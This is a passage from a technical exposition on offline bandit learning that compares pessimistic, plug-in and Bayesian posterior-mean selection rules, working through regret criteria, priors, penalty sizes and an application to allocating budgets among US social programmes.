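This standard can be criticized for favoring pessimism. Its difficulty measure is nearly proportional to the best action's penalty, so it allows large regret in the cases where the pessimistic rule has it. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) calls the standard a "special objective" and observes that, without the weighting, pessimism is only one of many worst-case optimal heuristics.

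With two actions, we could just as easily divide by the error in estimating the inferior action's value. The worst-case ratio on this log would then be 0.99 for the optimistic rule and 99 for the pessimistic rule. This measure also has a rationale, since an inferior action is harder to rule out when there is little evidence about it.

The reply is that the original measure was not arbitrary, because it is defined in terms of an estimation problem, without reference to any selection rule. It also reflects the reasonable requirement that a learner do well when the data are informative about the best action. Xiao and colleagues are careful to say that their result "only provides a characterization of pessimism".

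This reply explains what the pessimistic rule is good at, but it gives no reason to expect a particular log to be informative about the best action. The difficulty measure also assumes that the estimator already knows which action is best, which is what the learner has to find out. Someone with reason to believe that the log covers the best action well can justify the weighting, but the same reason would support the pessimistic rule without the weighting.

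The same issue affects Jin and colleagues' earlier claim that pessimism is optimal by an information-theoretic standard. Xiao and colleagues interpret that result as another weighted worst case, with a weight that depends on the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

The pessimistic rule maximises worst-case return, the lowest value that the chosen action could have if the intervals hold. In the running example, minimising worst-case regret over the same intervals led to a different choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that maximising worst-case return (maximin) considers only an action's worst outcome, while the regret criterion compares an action's outcome with the best achievable in the same circumstances. The two criteria lead to the same choice only in special cases.

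Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with a drawing of two actions. The drawing has no numbers, but intervals with the same features would put action 1's true mean between 0.4 and 0.6 and action 2's between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Choice | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

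Maximising worst-case return selects action 1. The two actions have the same worst-case regret, and choosing between them at random halves the worst-case expected regret. This is because each action's regret is largest when the other action is much better, which can't be true of both at once, so a learner who randomises has an even chance of choosing the better one. But randomising has a lower worst-case return than action 1, because both actions could be at the bottom of their intervals together.

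With two actions and a learner that does not randomise, minimising worst-case regret usually gives the plug-in choice. Suppose the intervals are m_1 ± b_1 and m_2 ± b_2. The largest regret is m_2 − m_1 + b_1 + b_2 from choosing action 1 and m_1 − m_2 + b_1 + b_2 from choosing action 2. The penalties add b_1 + b_2 to both, so the action with the higher sample mean has the lower worst-case regret.

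The result can change with more actions. If two or more actions share the highest upper end, the worst-case regret of any choice is that upper end minus the chosen action's lower end. The pessimistic choice, which has the highest lower end, then has the smallest worst-case regret.

This happens easily in the running example, which has 1,000 records of A and 10 of B. The worst-case regret was 0.447 for A and 0.415 for B, so B was the better choice by this standard. If we add an action C with 10 records and an average of 0.60, and leave the penalties unchanged, C's interval runs from 0.132 to 1. A's worst-case regret is still 0.447, but B's rises to 0.768, because C's true mean might be 1 while B's is 0.232. The learner should now switch from B to A, even though nobody would choose C, which has the highest worst-case regret of the three.

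Some decision theorists consider this sensitivity a serious fault in the regret criterion. Manski reports Chernoff's early objection that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski replies that obeying this principle is not a virtue in itself, and that minimising worst-case regret never leads to a dominated choice, meaning one that another option matches or beats in every case. The pessimistic and plug-in rules avoid the problem if alpha is fixed, since each action's score depends only on its own records.

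Maximising worst-case return has a more serious problem if the learner applies it before seeing any data, because it can select a rule that ignores the data. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) shows this with two treatments. Suppose treatment *a*'s true mean could be as low as 0.3 and treatment *b*'s as low as 0.1. Always choosing *a* guarantees an expected return of at least 0.3. If the means are 0.3 and 0.1, a rule that chooses *b* only after some results has a positive chance of choosing *b*, so its expected return is below 0.3. The criterion therefore selects *a* whatever the results are.

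According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), maximin typically leads to rules that keep the status quo whatever the evidence. Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. If every treatment's mean could be as low as 0, all rules can tie, so the criterion may not select one.

The pessimistic rule avoids this because it uses the log to rule out values outside the intervals before it considers the worst case. Whether it behaves sensibly therefore depends on how the intervals are chosen, which the max-min principle does not determine.

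### The axioms behind max-min choice

Another defence of the pessimistic rule starts from principles of rational preference. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler about a person who compares options without knowing the probabilities of their outcomes. If the person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then for some set of probability distributions, the person always prefers the option with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set.

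Most of the axioms are standard requirements, such as being able to rank all the options consistently. Two are more distinctive:

- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

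For example, suppose one bet pays 1 if an untested treatment works and another pays 1 if it fails. A person who knows nothing about the treatment might be indifferent between them. Tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take gives a 50% chance of winning whether or not the treatment works. An uncertainty-averse person can strictly prefer the coin toss to either bet, while someone who maximises expected utility under a single probability would be indifferent among all three.

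If we take the theorem's set of distributions to be the values inside the confidence intervals, the max-min choice is the pessimistic one. But the theorem does not require that set. The set represents the person's own preferences, and the axioms do not restrict its size or how it relates to the data. Someone whose set contains a single distribution satisfies every axiom while maximising expected utility, with no penalty for uncertainty, so the axioms permit pessimism but do not require it.

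The axioms also concern whether a person's preferences are consistent, not how well the choices turn out. A hospital could follow them and still have large regret on every log where the best treatment is rare. Xiao and colleagues accept that a user whose preferences satisfy the axioms should choose this way, but note that the axioms do not settle whether pessimism can be justified in terms of regret. They present their own analysis as the answer, and it justifies the plug-in and optimistic rules as well as the pessimistic one.

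## Average performance under a prior

A worst-case guarantee covers every possible set of true values, even implausible ones. A learner who knows which values are likely can express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the true values before seeing the log. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the log, which gives the posterior distribution. The learner can then aim for the highest expected reward, averaged over the problems the prior describes.

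### Why the highest posterior mean is the best choice

Suppose the true values are drawn from the prior. Once the learner has seen the log, the expected reward from choosing an action is that action's posterior mean, so choosing the action with the highest posterior mean maximises expected reward. A random choice can't do better, because its expected reward is a weighted average of the posterior means. This is true for every log, so it is also true on average over logs. The value of the best action doesn't depend on the learner's choice, so the same rule minimises expected regret.

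Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) give this proof for contextual bandits in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, applying the argument separately in each context. A further penalty either leaves the choice unchanged or moves it to an action whose posterior mean is no higher, so it can't improve average performance and will usually reduce it. The proof makes no assumption about coverage, but it does assume that the agent stops learning once it has chosen, since an agent that keeps learning after deployment can gain from trying uncertain actions.

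The posterior mean also avoids the optimizer's curse, because the chosen action's true value equals its posterior mean on average. The first part of the decomposition by Jin and colleagues, which is the amount by which the score overstates the chosen action's value, therefore averages zero without a penalty.

### How the posterior mean discounts thin data

For normally distributed rewards with variance v, and a normal prior with mean mu_0 and standard deviation s, the posterior mean of action a is

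(n_a·m_a + c·mu_0)/(n_a + c), where c = v/s².

The prior has the same effect as c extra records with an average of mu_0. The estimate for an action with many records stays close to its sample mean, while the estimate for an action with few records moves a long way towards mu_0. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

In the running example, A has 1,000 records with an average reward of 0.60, and B has 10 with an average of 0.70. We assume a prior mean of 0.5 for both actions and a reward variance of 0.25.

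| Prior standard deviation | Prior's weight in records | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.598 | 0.557 | A |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.600 | 0.657 | B |

With the narrower prior, a true mean of 0.70 would be unusual, so the learner attributes most of B's good average to luck and makes the same choice as the pessimistic rule. With the wider prior, the learner discounts B's average less. The choice switches at a prior standard deviation of about 0.157.

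A further penalty of one posterior standard deviation makes the learner switch to A under the wider prior. The standard deviations are 0.016 for A and 0.140 for B, so subtracting them from the posterior means gives 0.584 for A and 0.517 for B. The switch lowers expected reward by 0.057, and B is the better action with a probability of about 66%.

Shrinkage is not always pessimistic. If the sample means were 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, the plug-in and pessimistic rules would both choose A. Under the narrower prior, however, the posterior means would be 0.402 and 0.457, so the Bayesian learner would choose B. It is clear from the log that A is mediocre, but ten records provide little information about B, which may well be average.

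A prior can also include trust in the behaviour policy. Take the earlier log with 100 records of a common action and 4 of a rare one, and suppose the learner knows that the gap is 0.5 but not the overall level of rewards. If p is the prior probability that the common action is better, the posterior mean favours that action when its lead in sample means is above

−0.26·log(p/(1 − p)).

When p is 0.82, the posterior-mean rule has a threshold of −0.4, the same as the pessimistic rule with alpha = −1. The two rules are then identical, and subtracting another penalty from the posterior mean would count the same trust twice. At p = 0.675, the pessimistic and plug-in rules both have an expected regret of 0.082, while the posterior-mean rule, with a threshold of −0.19, has an expected regret of 0.074.

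### Greedy and pessimistic policies on problems drawn from a prior

Aouali and colleagues also bound the expected regret of the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest posterior mean in each context. The bound is proportional to the posterior standard deviation of the best action's reward, averaged over contexts, logs and problems, and doesn't include uncertainty about other actions. Jin and colleagues needed a penalty to get a bound of this form, because their guarantee has to hold for every set of true values.

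The 2024 version of the theorem is too strong. Its proof treats the best action as fixed, although which action is best depends on the unknown values. If 1,000 unlogged actions have independent values from a standard normal prior, any choice among them has an expected regret of about 3.2, but the stated bound can be as low as 1.5. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a 2026 thesis by Aouali, gives a version that controls the errors for all K actions at once. Its bound adds a factor that grows with log K and a separate term that shrinks as 1/sqrt(n).

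The thesis also shows how the bound depends on coverage when the behaviour policy ignores the context. If rho is the probability that this policy takes the best action, d is the number of features and n is the number of records, expected regret is at most of order

sqrt(average of d/(n·rho + 1)) + sqrt(log(K)/n),

ignoring other logarithmic factors. The average is over contexts and problems. Here 1/rho has much the same role as the coverage coefficient C\* had in the pessimistic guarantee, so a greedy learner with the right prior can manage without all-policy coverage.

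The thesis also contains the simulation mentioned earlier, in which the greedy policy did better on average than the pessimistic one. Contexts have ten features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and there are 100 or 1,000 actions. The simulation draws each problem separately from a prior in which the actions' parameters depend on 5, 10 or 20 shared unknown quantities. Reward noise has variance 1. Both policies use the same posterior, but the pessimistic one subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each predicted reward.

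The greedy policy's advantage here is weak evidence about pessimism in practice, because the learner's prior was the one that generated the problems, and with the right prior the greedy policy must perform best on average. The penalty was also large. With ten features, the thesis multiplies the posterior standard deviation by at least 3.2, and by 5.2 for a failure probability of 0.05. A smaller penalty would have changed fewer choices and lowered average performance less.

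### When the aim is to limit large regret

Earlier work by Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model but chose policies pessimistically. Aouali and colleagues point out that this work holds the log fixed, whereas their own measure averages over logs. But the proof above works for each log separately, so fixing the log doesn't in itself favour pessimism. The choice between pessimistic and plug-in selection changes when the learner wants to control something other than an average.

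Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, look for the policy that minimises the 1 − delta quantile of regret under the posterior, where delta is a small probability. With delta = 0.1, this is the policy with the lowest bound that regret stays within with at least 90% posterior probability.

The table shows three objectives applied to the running example, with a prior standard deviation of 0.3. The last column gives the reward that each policy exceeds with 90% probability.

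| Policy | Expected regret | 90% quantile of regret | Reward exceeded with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.089 | 0.237 | 0.580 |
| Always B | 0.032 | 0.124 | 0.477 |
| A 25% of the time, B 75% | 0.046 | 0.098 | 0.508 |

B has the highest posterior mean, so it has the lowest expected regret. A is best for someone who wants a reliable reward. Petrik and colleagues show that, for a normal posterior and a learner who does not randomise, a lower-confidence-bound rule is exactly optimal for getting a reliable reward. At 90% confidence, the rule subtracts 1.28 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean.

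The mixed policy has the lowest 90% quantile of regret for the same reason that randomising lowered worst-case regret earlier. Each action has high regret only when the other is much better. This protection depends on a fresh random draw each time someone uses the policy. If a hospital drew once and gave every patient the same treatment, its regret would be that of the treatment drawn.

#### How BRMOB chooses the probabilities

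Petrik and colleagues' algorithm, BRMOB (Bayesian Regret Minimization for Offline Bandits), extends this idea to many actions. The exact quantile is hard to compute because regret depends on the maximum of many correlated values, so the algorithm minimises an upper bound on it:

1. For a candidate policy and each action a, compute the posterior mean and standard deviation of a's advantage over the policy.
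2. Add z standard deviations to the mean, where z is the 1 − delta/k quantile of the standard normal distribution. With probability at least 1 − delta, no action's advantage exceeds its limit. (If there are few features, the algorithm uses a smaller multiplier based on their number.)
3. Choose the action probabilities that make the largest of these k limits as small as possible.

The third step is a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The algorithm can then divide delta unevenly between the actions to tighten the bound, solve the problem again, and keep the policy with the lowest bound.

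BRMOB often randomises because the standard deviation in step 1 is for the difference between an action's value and the policy's value. If the policy sometimes takes an uncertain action, its value rises and falls partly with that action's value, so the difference is less uncertain. Giving some weight to an uncertain action can therefore reduce the risk of missing out on it, whereas a lower-confidence-bound rule always counts the uncertainty against it.

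However, the guarantee for BRMOB assumes good coverage. In the simplest case, where each action has its own parameter, every action must make up at least a fixed share of the log. This condition is much stronger than the single-policy coverage that the pessimistic guarantee requires.

#### Does penalising uncertainty raise regret?

Petrik and colleagues argue that lower-confidence-bound rules are unsuitable for minimising Bayesian regret, because an uncertain action may turn out very good as well as very bad. Their example has one action with a known value of 0 and k − 1 actions with independent, uncertain values, each with posterior mean beta·sigma and posterior standard deviation sigma. A rule that subtracts beta standard deviations from the posterior mean gives every action a score of 0, and they assume the rule breaks the tie in favour of the known action.

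Theorem 5.3 in the paper gives a lower bound on the regret quantile for this choice and an upper bound for the greedy one. The first grows with beta and the second doesn't, so a sufficiently large penalty must do worse than none. With ten actions and delta = 0.1, the two bounds establish this for beta above about 2.3. (Petrik and colleagues state a lower threshold, but it does not follow from their inequality.)

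We can calculate the quantiles directly for ten actions. The table gives the 90% quantile of regret in units of sigma.

| Policy | Uncertain actions lead by 0.5 sigma | Uncertain actions lead by 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Known action (pessimistic) | 2.77 | 5.27 |
| One uncertain action (greedy) | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| All nine uncertain actions equally often | 2.15 | 2.15 |

With a lead of 3 sigma, the penalty does serious harm. With a lead of 0.5 sigma, the known action has a slightly lower quantile than the greedy choice, although its expected reward is also lower. The greedy learner risks both choosing a bad action and missing a very good one, while the learner who takes the known action risks only missing a very good one. The order switches at a lead of about 0.66 sigma.

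The paper's claim that a penalty is guaranteed to increase regret in such problems therefore holds only for large penalties. The example also shows that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean does not always minimise a quantile of regret. Spreading the choice over the nine uncertain actions does better than both rules in both columns, with the same expected reward as the greedy rule.

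Petrik and colleagues tested BRMOB on three kinds of synthetic problem with delta = 0.1 and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the first two kinds, each action had its own parameter. The first had prior means of zero and either 5 or 50 actions, and the second had differing prior means and 50 actions. The third kind had four features and 10, 50 or 100 actions. They compared BRMOB with the greedy rule, with a method that picks the single action with the lowest quantile of regret across 4,000 posterior samples, and with FlatOPO, the pessimistic rule of Hong and colleagues.

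BRMOB had clearly lower regret than the others, particularly when the posterior was very uncertain, though problems with far more actions than features were hard for it. The greedy rule did much better than FlatOPO, partly because FlatOPO subtracts a large penalty of sqrt(5·d·log(1/delta)) posterior standard deviations. That is about 7.6 with five features and 24 with fifty, compared with the 1.28 that is optimal for a 90% guarantee on reward. But Petrik and colleagues tried other multipliers, and FlatOPO didn't beat the greedy rule with any of them. They measured regret under the learner's own posterior, so these experiments, like Aouali's, don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

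### How wrong does the prior have to be?

One objection is that real learners rarely know the right prior. In the normal model, an error in the prior mean shifts the posterior mean by that error times the prior's weight. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, this weight is 2.4% for A and 71% for B. The log therefore corrects a bad prior for A but does little to correct one for B, the action on which the two rules disagree. Raising the prior mean from 0.50 to 0.56 is enough to switch the choice from A to B.

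An error in the prior's standard deviation has a different effect. Suppose the true means come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The learner knows the value of one action exactly and has ten records of each rare action, with a reward variance of 0.25. The table gives the average gain over always taking the known action, for a learner who uses the correct prior and for one who uses a standard deviation of 0.3 instead. The penalty is one posterior standard deviation, calculated from the learner's prior.

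| Number of rare actions | Right prior, no penalty | Right prior, penalty | Too-wide prior, no penalty | Too-wide prior, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.092 |

With one rare action, the penalty lowers average performance even though the learner's prior is three times too wide. The learner gives too much weight to ten records, but does so equally for good and bad averages, so subtracting a constant doesn't correct the mistake. With ten rare actions, the learner considers only the one with the best average, so the errors no longer cancel, and the penalty recovers most of the performance lost to the wrong prior.

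An error in the prior mean can justify a penalty even with a single rare action. Suppose the prior's standard deviation of 0.1 is correct, but rare actions are worse on average than the prior assumes, perhaps because experienced staff avoid them. The same penalty starts to improve results when the difference reaches about 0.06, a little over half a prior standard deviation. An error of that size would be hard to notice. If rare actions are better than the prior assumes, a penalty makes results worse.

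A seemingly neutral prior can fail in the example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, where ten inferior actions are each logged once. A learner with a uniform prior over means between 0 and 1 gives an action with one success a posterior mean of 2/3. This exceeds the best action's value of 1/2, so the learner makes the same mistakes as the plug-in rule. A prior with mean 1/4 and the weight of more than two records would prevent all of these mistakes.

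#### Does a Bayesian penalty help?

A learner who distrusts the prior could use the posterior to set a penalty. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) do this for medical treatment rules in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. They find a credible set, a region with 90% or 95% posterior probability, and choose the treatment whose lowest expected outcome over that set is highest. They show that, if the model is suitable, these lowest values become valid lower bounds in large samples whatever the true parameters are.

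With ten records, the prior still strongly affects the bound. Suppose B's true mean and its sample average are both 0.20. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower end of B's 95% credible interval is 0.25, which is above the true mean. A Hoeffding penalty avoids this problem because it uses no prior, but it is much larger.

#### Learning the prior from other actions

Another reply is to estimate the prior. Suppose a shop has 200 other products with 50 records each, and the reward variance is 0.25. The variance of their sample means is the prior variance s² plus the noise variance of 0.25/50 = 0.005. If the observed variance is 0.015, the estimate of s² is 0.010, so the estimated prior standard deviation is 0.1. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 0.08 to 0.11, well below 0.157, where the choice in the running example switches. With only five other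 products, the estimate would be almost useless.

Hierarchical priors extend this approach by modelling how actions are related. In the method of Aouali and colleagues, each action's parameters depend on unknown quantities that actions share, such as the themes of a film or the ingredients of a drug. Records of one action therefore provide information about others, including those missing from the log. With independent priors, the posterior for an unlogged action is the same as its prior.

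One test of the hierarchical method used MovieLens, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The experiment converted the ratings into five-number descriptions of users and films, simulated rewards from these, and estimated the prior by sorting films into five clusters. The hierarchical method beat the alternatives even though the data did not come from the model it assumed. None of the alternatives was a pessimistic version of the same method, so the test supports using estimated priors but doesn't show whether a penalty would have improved the result.

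The 2026 thesis also tested wrong priors by adding random amounts to the prior's parameters, between 0.5 and 1.0 in the mildest case and between 1.5 and 2.0 in the most severe. Performance fell as the errors grew, but the method still beat a Bayesian method that ignores the links between actions, especially when there were many actions. Errors in the prior mean reduced performance more than errors in the covariance. The comparison again included no pessimistic policy, and the thesis leaves open what guarantees hold under a wrong prior.

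An estimated prior works only if the rare action resembles the actions used to estimate it. Aouali and colleagues assume that the logged contexts and actions are independent of the true parameters, which rules out operators who avoid an action because they know it is bad. If B is rare for that reason, a prior mean estimated from 200 ordinary products will be too high for B, and more data on those products won't correct it. The learner would need to model how the operators chose, or find outside evidence about why B is rare.

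## How large the penalty should be

The multiplier alpha sets the size of the penalty. When alpha is zero, the pessimistic rule is the same as the plug-in rule, and when alpha is very large, the pessimistic rule picks the most common action in the log. A larger penalty rejects more of the rare actions that look good by luck, but also more of the rare actions that really are good, and these two effects grow at different rates.

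### What a larger penalty costs

The table repeats the earlier calculation for other values of alpha, using the same log of 100 records of a common action and 4 of a rare one. Rewards are again normal with variance 1, and the gap between the two mean rewards is 0.5. The pessimistic rule and the plug-in rule perform equally well when the probability that the common action is better equals the value in the fourth column.

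| Alpha | Regret if common action better | Regret if common action worse | Break-even probability | Probability at which this alpha is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.082 | – | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.042 | 0.139 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.019 | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.82 |
| −2 | 0.003 | 0.361 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Moving from 0 to −0.5 lowers regret by 0.039 if the common action is better and raises it by 0.057 if it is worse. Moving from −1 to −2 lowers regret by only another 0.017 in the first case and raises it by another 0.150 in the second. The plug-in rule's regret is 0.082, so no penalty can lower regret by more than that, but a penalty can raise it by up to 0.418.

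Passing the break-even point doesn't make a setting a good choice. At a probability of 0.78, alpha = −2 is no better than no penalty at all, and the best alpha is about −0.8. For a general gap g, the posterior calculation from the previous section gives the best setting for this log as

alpha = −(0.325/g)·log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the common action is better. If the gap were 1 instead of 0.5, the best alpha at p = 0.78 would be only about −0.4. The right penalty therefore depends on two quantities, p and g, that the learner doesn't know.

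### A critical value

One response is to choose the penalty that gives the best guarantee. Chernozhukov and colleagues, who revised their paper in October 2026, do this for any list of policies with estimated values and standard errors. Their rule subtracts lambda standard errors from each estimate. (When rewards have variance 1, a sample mean has a standard error of 1/sqrt(n_a), so lambda is alpha with the sign reversed.)

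For normally distributed estimates, their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − 2·beta, regret is at most

s_0·(q_0 + lambda) + s_max·max(q − lambda, 0).

Here s_0 is the standard error of the best policy, or the smallest one if several policies tie for best, and s_max is the largest standard error of any policy. The critical value q is the number such that, with probability 1 − beta, no policy's estimate is too high by more than q of its own standard errors. The critical value q_0 has the same definition but covers only the best policies.

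The first term limits how far the best policy's penalised estimate can fall below its true value. Chance can lower the estimate by up to q_0 standard errors, and the penalty lowers it by another lambda standard errors. The second term limits how far the chosen policy's penalised estimate can exceed its true value. Chance can raise the estimate by up to q standard errors, but the penalty lowers it by lambda standard errors.

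Raising lambda by 1 therefore adds s_0 to the bound and, while lambda is below q, subtracts s_max. Since s_max is at least as large as s_0, the bound never rises before lambda reaches q. At that point the noisiest policy no longer contributes to the bound, and raising lambda further only increases the first term.

In the example with 100 and 4 records, the standard errors are 0.1 and 0.5. With beta = 0.05, q_0 is 1.645 and q is about 1.95. The bounds then hold with at least 90% probability.

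| Lambda | Bound if common action best | Bound if rare action best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| 1.95 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.32 |

A penalty of 1.95 can raise regret, even though in this table it cuts one bound by two-thirds and leaves the other unchanged. The second bound is flat only because it is so loose. If the rare action is better by 0.5, the actual expected regret rises from 0.082 with no penalty to about 0.355 at lambda = 1.95. The critical value is a sensible upper limit on the penalty when this guarantee matters, but it is not evidence that a penalty of that size lowers regret on a particular log.

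The critical value depends on how many policies there are and how closely their errors are related. For 1,000 policies with independent errors, q is about 3.9. If two policies treat almost the same people in the same way, chance affects both estimates together, and the second policy hardly raises q. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore find q by simulation, using a form of the bootstrap:

1. Estimate the correlations between the errors of the different policies.
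2. Draw a set of random normal errors with those correlations, one for each policy in units of its standard error, and record the largest. Repeat this many times.
3. Set lambda to the 95th percentile of these largest errors.

The resulting lower bounds hold for all the policies at once with about 95% confidence, so they hold for whichever policy the rule selects.

### Choosing between social programmes

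Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their rule to 14 US social programmes already evaluated in randomised trials. They measured value by the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. A policy here is a way of dividing a budget between programmes. They considered programmes for adults over 25 and for younger people separately.

| | Plug-in choice | Estimated value | Lower bound | Penalised choice | Estimated value | Lower bound |
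|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | All to an employment support programme | 1.39 | −2.14 | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, 3% to job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Young people | All to Head Start | 1.84 | 0.48 | 51% to Head Start, 49% to a college grant | 1.64 | 0.76 |

For adults, the employment programme's estimate is 1.39 with a standard error of 1.11, while Medicaid's is 1.16 with a standard error of 0.04. The penalty is about 3.2 standard errors, so it lowers the employment programme's score by over 3 points more than Medicaid's, which outweighs the programme's lead of 0.23. The rule puts a little money into job training because the errors in its estimate are independent of those in Medicaid's, and a small share raises the overall estimate without making the whole allocation less certain.

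A large penalty doesn't always favour the most precise option. Among programmes for young people, the two with high estimates are both uncertain. The estimates are 1.84 for Head Start, a preschool programme, and 1.43 for the college grant, which goes to low-income students in Wisconsin. Their standard errors are 0.47 and 0.38. Splitting the budget between them reduces the standard error to about 0.30. Year Up, a job-training programme, has a standard error of only 0.03, but its estimate of 0.43 is too low for precision to make up the difference.

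The size of the penalty matters a good deal for adults. Suppose the whole budget had to go to one programme. The third candidate, job training, has an estimate of 1.38 with a standard error of 0.40. The rule would choose the employment programme only if lambda is below 0.014, job training from there to about 0.61, and Medicaid above that. A mild penalty would avoid the very uncertain employment programme and give up 0.01 in estimated value, but the full critical value would give up 0.22.

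The further step from job training to Medicaid may not be an improvement. If we had no prior view of the two programmes, we would infer from the estimates that job training is better with a probability of about 71%. But the eight adult estimates average 0.85. A Bayesian learner with that prior mean and a prior standard deviation of 0.4 would shrink the estimate for job training to about 1.12, leave Medicaid's near 1.16, and choose Medicaid even without a penalty.

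If the standard errors are right, the penalised rule lets the planner report with 95% confidence that the adult allocation returns at least $1.04 per dollar. The standard errors, which Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred from published intervals, cover only estimation error, not doubts about the original studies' methods. The lower bound of −2.14 for the plug-in choice, the employment programme, means that we know little about the programme, not that it is worse.

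*On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (Ponomarev and Semenova, 2024) gives an example in which the worse policy has the higher lower bound. Treatment slightly helps one of two groups of people and slightly harms the other, so the best policy treats only the first group. Outcomes without treatment have ten times the variance of outcomes with it, so the value of treating everyone is much easier to estimate than the value of the best policy.

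With 10,000 people, equal groups and a fair coin deciding who gets treatment in the trial, the 95% lower bound for treating everyone is higher on average than the bound for the better policy if treating everyone is worse by less than about 0.03. Ponomarev and Semenova consider this useful because they want a lower bound on the best achievable welfare, and a lower bound for any policy is also a lower bound for the best one. But choosing the policy with the highest lower bound can then mean choosing a worse policy. They also prove that the effect matters in large samples only when the margin condition fails, so that other policies can be extremely close to the best.

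### No single setting suits every log

The best penalty also depends on the probability that the behaviour policy takes the best action. C\* is 1 divided by this probability, and when C\* is below 2, the most common action is very likely the best one. Theorem 3 of Rashidinejad and colleagues shows that a penalty large enough to exploit this is too large for other logs.

Write the penalty as sqrt(L/n_a), so that L controls its size. (The theorem's printed definition of L contains an extra square root, which the discussion after it drops.) The theorem gives two lower bounds for problems with two actions:

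- For C\* = 1.5, some problem has regret of at least order exp(−32·L) times a factor that shrinks no faster than 1/N.
- For C\* = 6, some problem has regret of at least order sqrt(L/N), up to a maximum of order 1.

When C\* is 1.5, the regret of choosing the most-logged action falls exponentially with N. The pessimistic rule can approach that rate only if L grows like a power of N. But if L grows like sqrt(N), the second bound shrinks as N^(−1/4), and if L grows like N, it doesn't shrink. The standard choice, with L growing like log(N), gives nearly the best rate for C\* = 6 but not for C\* = 1.5.

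With C\* = 6 and 10,000 records, about 1,667 records are for the best action. The best action's penalty exceeds the other action's by about 1.35·sqrt(L/N). Under the standard choice (delta = 1/N), L is about 5.3 and the difference is about 0.03, so the rule will usually miss a best action whose advantage is smaller than 0.03. If L is instead sqrt(N), or 100, that threshold rises to 0.135.

With two or more contexts this conflict disappears from the rates, as the earlier guarantee for all C\* showed. However, the proof uses a penalty of

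sqrt(2000·log(2·S·k/delta)/n),

where S is the number of contexts, k is the number of actions and n is the count for the pair of context and action. This is about 63 times the Hoeffding penalty for the same pair. With 10,000 records, two contexts and two actions, every penalty would exceed 1, the whole range of rewards. An action with 2,000 records could beat one with 2,500 only if its average were higher by about 0.36. The constant makes the proof work, and nobody should read it as a recommendation.

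### Penalties that use the variance

The Hoeffding penalty does not depend on how much an action's rewards vary. The variance-based bound of Maurer and Pontil can be much smaller when rewards are nearly constant, as with clicks on advertisements.

Suppose 2% of visitors click on an advertisement. With two actions, delta = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.047, more than twice the click rate itself, and the variance-based penalty is 0.023. With 100,000 records, the penalties fall to 0.0047 and 0.0014. A good advertisement therefore needs much less data to overtake a common one under the variance-based penalty.

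With few records, the variance-based penalty is larger than the Hoeffding penalty. Action B in the running example has 10 records with an average of 0.70. Its Hoeffding penalty is 0.468, but its variance-based penalty is about 1.59, because the variance-based bound has a second term that allows for error in the estimated variance and is large when there are few records.

Without that term, the penalty is only a multiple of the estimated standard error, so an action whose few rewards happen to be identical gets no penalty. Suppose there are 100 inferior actions, each with three records, and each gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The probability that at least one of them has three rewards of 1 is about 79%. That action has an estimated variance of zero, so it scores 1 and is chosen over the best action, which always gives 1/2. A penalty based only on estimated standard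 errors is therefore safer for large trials like those of the social programmes than for actions with few records, where pessimism matters most.

### One penalty per action or one per policy

With many contexts, the learner can penalise each action within each context, or subtract a single penalty from the estimated value of a whole policy. Errors in different contexts partly cancel, and the second method accounts for this.

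Suppose there are 100 equally common contexts with two actions each, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 0.1. The estimated value of a whole policy then has a standard error of only 0.01. There are 2^100 policies to cover, so the critical value rises to about 7.0, compared with 3.5 for the 200 separate estimates. Even so, the policy's penalty is only 0.07, while the separate penalties average 0.35. (Both methods make the plug-in choice here, because the uncertainty is equal everywhere. But the policy-level method can guarantee more.)

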